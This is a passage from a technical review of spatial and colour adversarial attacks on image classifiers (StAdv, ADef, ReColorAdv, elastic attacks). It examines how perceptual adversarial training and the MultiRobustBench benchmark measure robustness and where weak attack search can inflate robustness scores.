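If ε bounds every component of every flow vector, the allowed flows form a box, so projection clips each component, as it does for a rotation angle and two shifts.

*MultiRobustBench* uses StAdv radii up to 0.1 and keeps the smoothness penalty, with τ = 0.0025/ε. At ε = 0.05, τ is 0.05, the value used in 2018. Doubling every displacement doubles the roughness, so dividing by ε keeps the penalty equally important at every radius.

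Combining a bound on the flow with a smoothness penalty R leaves the threat model unclear. If the bound alone defines the allowed set, that set includes rough flows, but the penalty steers the search away from them. An image that only a rough flow can get misclassified may then be counted as robust. If smoothness is part of the threat model, the definition needs a limit on R, which the penalty does not set.

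The elastic attack avoids this problem. It belongs to a suite that Kang and colleagues published in 2019 for testing networks against attacks not seen in training. As *MultiRobustBench* describes it, the attack optimizes a field W whose entries lie between −ε and ε, and blurs W with a Gaussian filter to obtain the flow. Every W in this range produces a smooth flow, so the attack needs no smoothness penalty, and clipping W is an exact projection.

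### ADef: the smallest warp, checked afterwards

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) iteratively searches for the smallest warp that causes an error and checks the bound only at the end.

1. For every pixel, multiply the gradient of the score gap between a wrong label and the correct one by the slope of the image at that pixel. The result D says how fast the gap closes as the pixel's sampling point moves.
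2. Choose the displacement field with the smallest sum of squares that would close the gap if the network were linear. This field is proportional to D.
3. Smooth the field with a Gaussian filter and rescale it so that it still closes the gap.
4. Do this for several wrong labels, apply the smallest field and repeat until the network errs.

Flat regions have no slope, so nearly all movement happens at edges. The attack counts as a success if no pixel has moved more than 3 positions in total.

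The search minimizes the sum of squared displacements, but the test limits the largest displacement. Suppose the gap is 4 and there are two pixels, one that closes the gap by 1 for each position it moves and another that closes it by 0.5. Without smoothing, the least-squares field moves them by 3.2 and 1.6 positions. The first displacement exceeds the limit, so the attack fails, even though moving both pixels by 2.67 positions would close the gap and stay within the limit.

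On four undefended networks for MNIST and ImageNet, ADef succeeded on 98.9% to 99.9% of the correctly classified images, in four to seven iterations on average. On an ImageNet network, its success rate fell from 99.1% without smoothing to 67.5% with a smoothing filter of standard deviation 8. The limit of 3 positions was the same in both cases, so if that limit alone defines the allowed set, the wide filter made the network appear more than 31 points more robust.

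The results on defended MNIST networks are harder to interpret. ADef fooled two networks trained on L∞ PGD examples on 6.7% and 20.4% of images, but it fooled two networks trained on its own examples on 54.2% and 45.1%. One possible reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so the networks trained on it see only images that barely cross the decision boundary. Another is that the PGD-trained networks may be less robust than they look, as grid search showed for an L∞-trained MNIST network in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation experiments. Alaifari and colleagues do not report trying every whole-pixel shift of up to 3 pixels on the images where ADef failed. This check would have needed little compute, and those shifts also satisfy ADef's displacement limit.

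### One function for all colours

ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes the colours of pixels instead of their positions. It chooses a function that maps each colour to a new one and applies it to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The attack stores the function's values on a grid of colours, so the number of unknowns doesn't depend on the image size. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes earlier colour attacks as shifting the hue and saturation of the whole image by random amounts.

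A bound limits how far any colour may move, and a smoothness term like StAdv's keeps similar colours together. Laidlaw and Feizi measure colour in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equal to people. In their example, the same attack in RGB left bright green artefacts.

The search shares the weakness of bounded StAdv, because the smoothness term penalizes some functions that the bound allows. *MultiRobustBench* weights this term by 0.0036/ε. None of the StAdv, ADef or ReColorAdv papers described here compares several optimizers on one network at one bound, so it is unknown how much weak search inflates their robustness figures.

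### Why perceptual training beat training on StAdv

On CIFAR-10, a network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on AlexNet-bounded perceptual attacks had 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on StAdv itself. The perceptually trained network also had higher accuracy under ReColorAdv than a network trained on ReColorAdv. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | No attack | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
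|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 86.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| StAdv, double bound | 83.9 | 76.1 | 13.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| ReColorAdv, double bound | 92.0 | 0.3 | 81.2 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 46.4 | 71.0 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conjectured that training on a wider range of changes helps a network generalize to new images, even within one threat model. To test this, they doubled the training bound and kept the test bound fixed. Accuracy under StAdv rose to 76.1%, well above that of the perceptually trained network, while accuracy on unattacked images fell by 2.3 points.

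Other results also suggest that the size of the set of changes allowed during training matters. Reducing the radius of AlexNet-bounded training from 1 to 0.7 cut accuracy under StAdv from 64.5% to 33.2%. In self-bounded training, adding a projection that keeps the training images closer to the originals cut it from 46.4% to 17.9%. On ImageNet-100, training on StAdv gave 65.3% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 51.3% for the better of the two perceptually trained networks. Perceptual training therefore has no general advantage against warps.

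The bound used in training is therefore enough to explain the reversal, but the experiment doesn't rule out a weak attack search during training. Training used 10 attack iterations and testing used 200. If 10 iterations cover only part of the allowed flows, doubling the bound would help by letting them reach warps that the longer test attack finds. Training at the original bound with 200 iterations would separate the two explanations, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not report such a run.

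The search during testing may also have been weak. The 64.5% comes from a single attack, with no mention of restarts. The same network does far worse under the Lagrangian attack, but that attack searches a different allowed set, so its success doesn't prove that StAdv missed adversarial examples in its own set. Showing that would require running a second optimizer on the same bounded flows.

### How the benchmarks run the attacks

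Kang and colleagues' suite contains elastic attacks, two attacks that change an image's JPEG encoding within an L1 or L∞ limit, and attacks that add snow, fog or striped Gabor noise. *MultiRobustBench* reused the elastic and JPEG attacks to rank CIFAR-10 networks. It added L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, StAdv, ReColorAdv and an LPIPS-bounded attack, for a total of nine types. The 2023 ranking tested 16 networks against each type at 20 radii, or 180 attacks in all.

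The amount of search varies a lot between types:

- **StAdv and ReColorAdv** use the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with the smoothness penalty, for 20 iterations. Laidlaw and colleagues used ten times as many in their tests.
- **The LPIPS ball** gets both perceptual attacks at 40 iterations each, and an image counts as robust only if both fail.
- **The Lp balls** get two attacks from AutoAttack. The benchmark leaves out the other two, including the only one that works without gradients, to save time.
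- **The elastic and JPEG attacks** run with the default settings of the original suite.

The paper mentions no restarts for StAdv, ReColorAdv or the LPIPS attacks. It accepts only deterministic networks with usable gradients, because most of its attacks would give inaccurate estimates of other networks' robustness.

For each image, a binary search over 20 radii looks for the smallest one at which the attack succeeds, using at most five runs instead of 20. The search finds this radius if the attack is perfect, but can miss it if the attack is weak. For example, if a weak attack would succeed at the sixth radius but fails at the tenth, a search that tries the tenth first moves on to larger radii and never tests the sixth. The image then counts as robust at radii where the attack could have fooled the network. Running the attack at all 20 radii and keeping the smallest success would prevent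 this, but would take at least four times as much computation.

The benchmark also tests rotations, shears and other global transformations, but leaves them out of the ranking because they are much weaker than StAdv. It runs PGD on the entries of the transformation matrix, which is similar to the gradient search that did so badly on rotations and shifts. Small limits may partly explain why these attacks are weak, since changing a matrix entry by at most 0.1 allows a rotation of only about 6°. Without a grid search at the same limits, it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from using PGD.

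### Comparing scores across threat models

Averaging a network's accuracy over several attacks favours defences against attacks with small radii. One remedy is to match the radii by how visible the changes are. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this for ImageNet-100, but at their "medium" radii participants noticed 17% of StAdv's warps and 42% of ReColorAdv's recolourings. Networks trained on each attack keep similar accuracy at these radii, 65% for StAdv and 69% for ReColorAdv. At the larger StAdv radius, where participants noticed 37% of the warps, the StAdv accuracy falls to 45%. Warps therefore look much harder to resist than recolourings of similar visibility.

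Kang and colleagues divide by a reference accuracy instead. For each attack type, they add up a network's accuracy over all radii, divide by the same sum for the best achievable network and multiply by 100. *MultiRobustBench* divides at each radius before averaging, and calls the result the competitiveness ratio. If a network has 80% and 10% accuracy at two radii where the reference has 90% and 40%, Kang and colleagues' score is 100 × 90/130, or 69. The competitiveness ratio is the average of 89 and 25, or 57, so failures at large radii count for more.

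The best achievable accuracy is unknown, so *MultiRobustBench* approximates it with small ResNet-18 networks, each trained on one attack at one radius. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues show how unreliable such a reference can be. Perceptual training would score 120 out of 100 relative to the StAdv-trained network's 53.9% accuracy, but 85 relative to the network trained at double the bound.

Dividing by a reference network's accuracy corrects for differences in difficulty between threat models, but not for weak search. Suppose a defence has a true robust accuracy of 20% and the reference has 40%, so the score should be 50. If the attack misses half of the vulnerable images for each network, the accuracies appear to be 60% and 70%, and the score is 86. If the reference has also overfitted to the attack and its accuracy appears to be 90%, the score is 67. A ranking on one attack type can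 still be right if the attack misses errors at similar rates on every network, but the Wasserstein and LPIPS results show that these rates often differ.

The mix of attacks affects the ranking too. Five of the nine types limit an Lp norm of the pixels or the JPEG encoding. The network with the best average score, 67.8, had trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. When *MultiRobustBench* ranks networks by their worst score over all 180 attacks, three different networks lead, two of them trained on LPIPS attacks. The best worst-case score is 3.3, so at least one attack reduces even this network's accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from guessing.

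A single attack type can determine the overall worst-case score. In a separate experiment with perceptually trained networks, longer training raised the worst-case score for every attack type except elastic, but the overall worst-case score fell. Elastic attacks and StAdv were also the hardest types on average, with best scores of 38.5 and 50.4, even though StAdv had half as many iterations as each LPIPS attack.

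*MultiRobustBench* also reports a stability constant, which compares attacks seen in training with other attacks of similar difficulty. For each pair of attacks on which the reference networks' errors differ by at most 3 points, it divides the difference in a network's accuracy by the difference in reference error. The constant is the largest of these ratios. If two attacks have reference errors 0.01 points apart and the network's accuracy differs by 50 points, the ratio is 5,000. The published values range from 1.75 to 5,823, and random variation in training the reference networks could change them considerably.

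Even within this benchmark, scores can come from attacks of different strength. The paper describes a perceptually trained network with a million extra synthetic training images as the new leader, with an average score of 69.1. But to save computation, that experiment used weaker Lp attacks than the leaderboard does, and the paper warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The network leads by only 1.4 points, so the stronger attacks could reverse the ranking.
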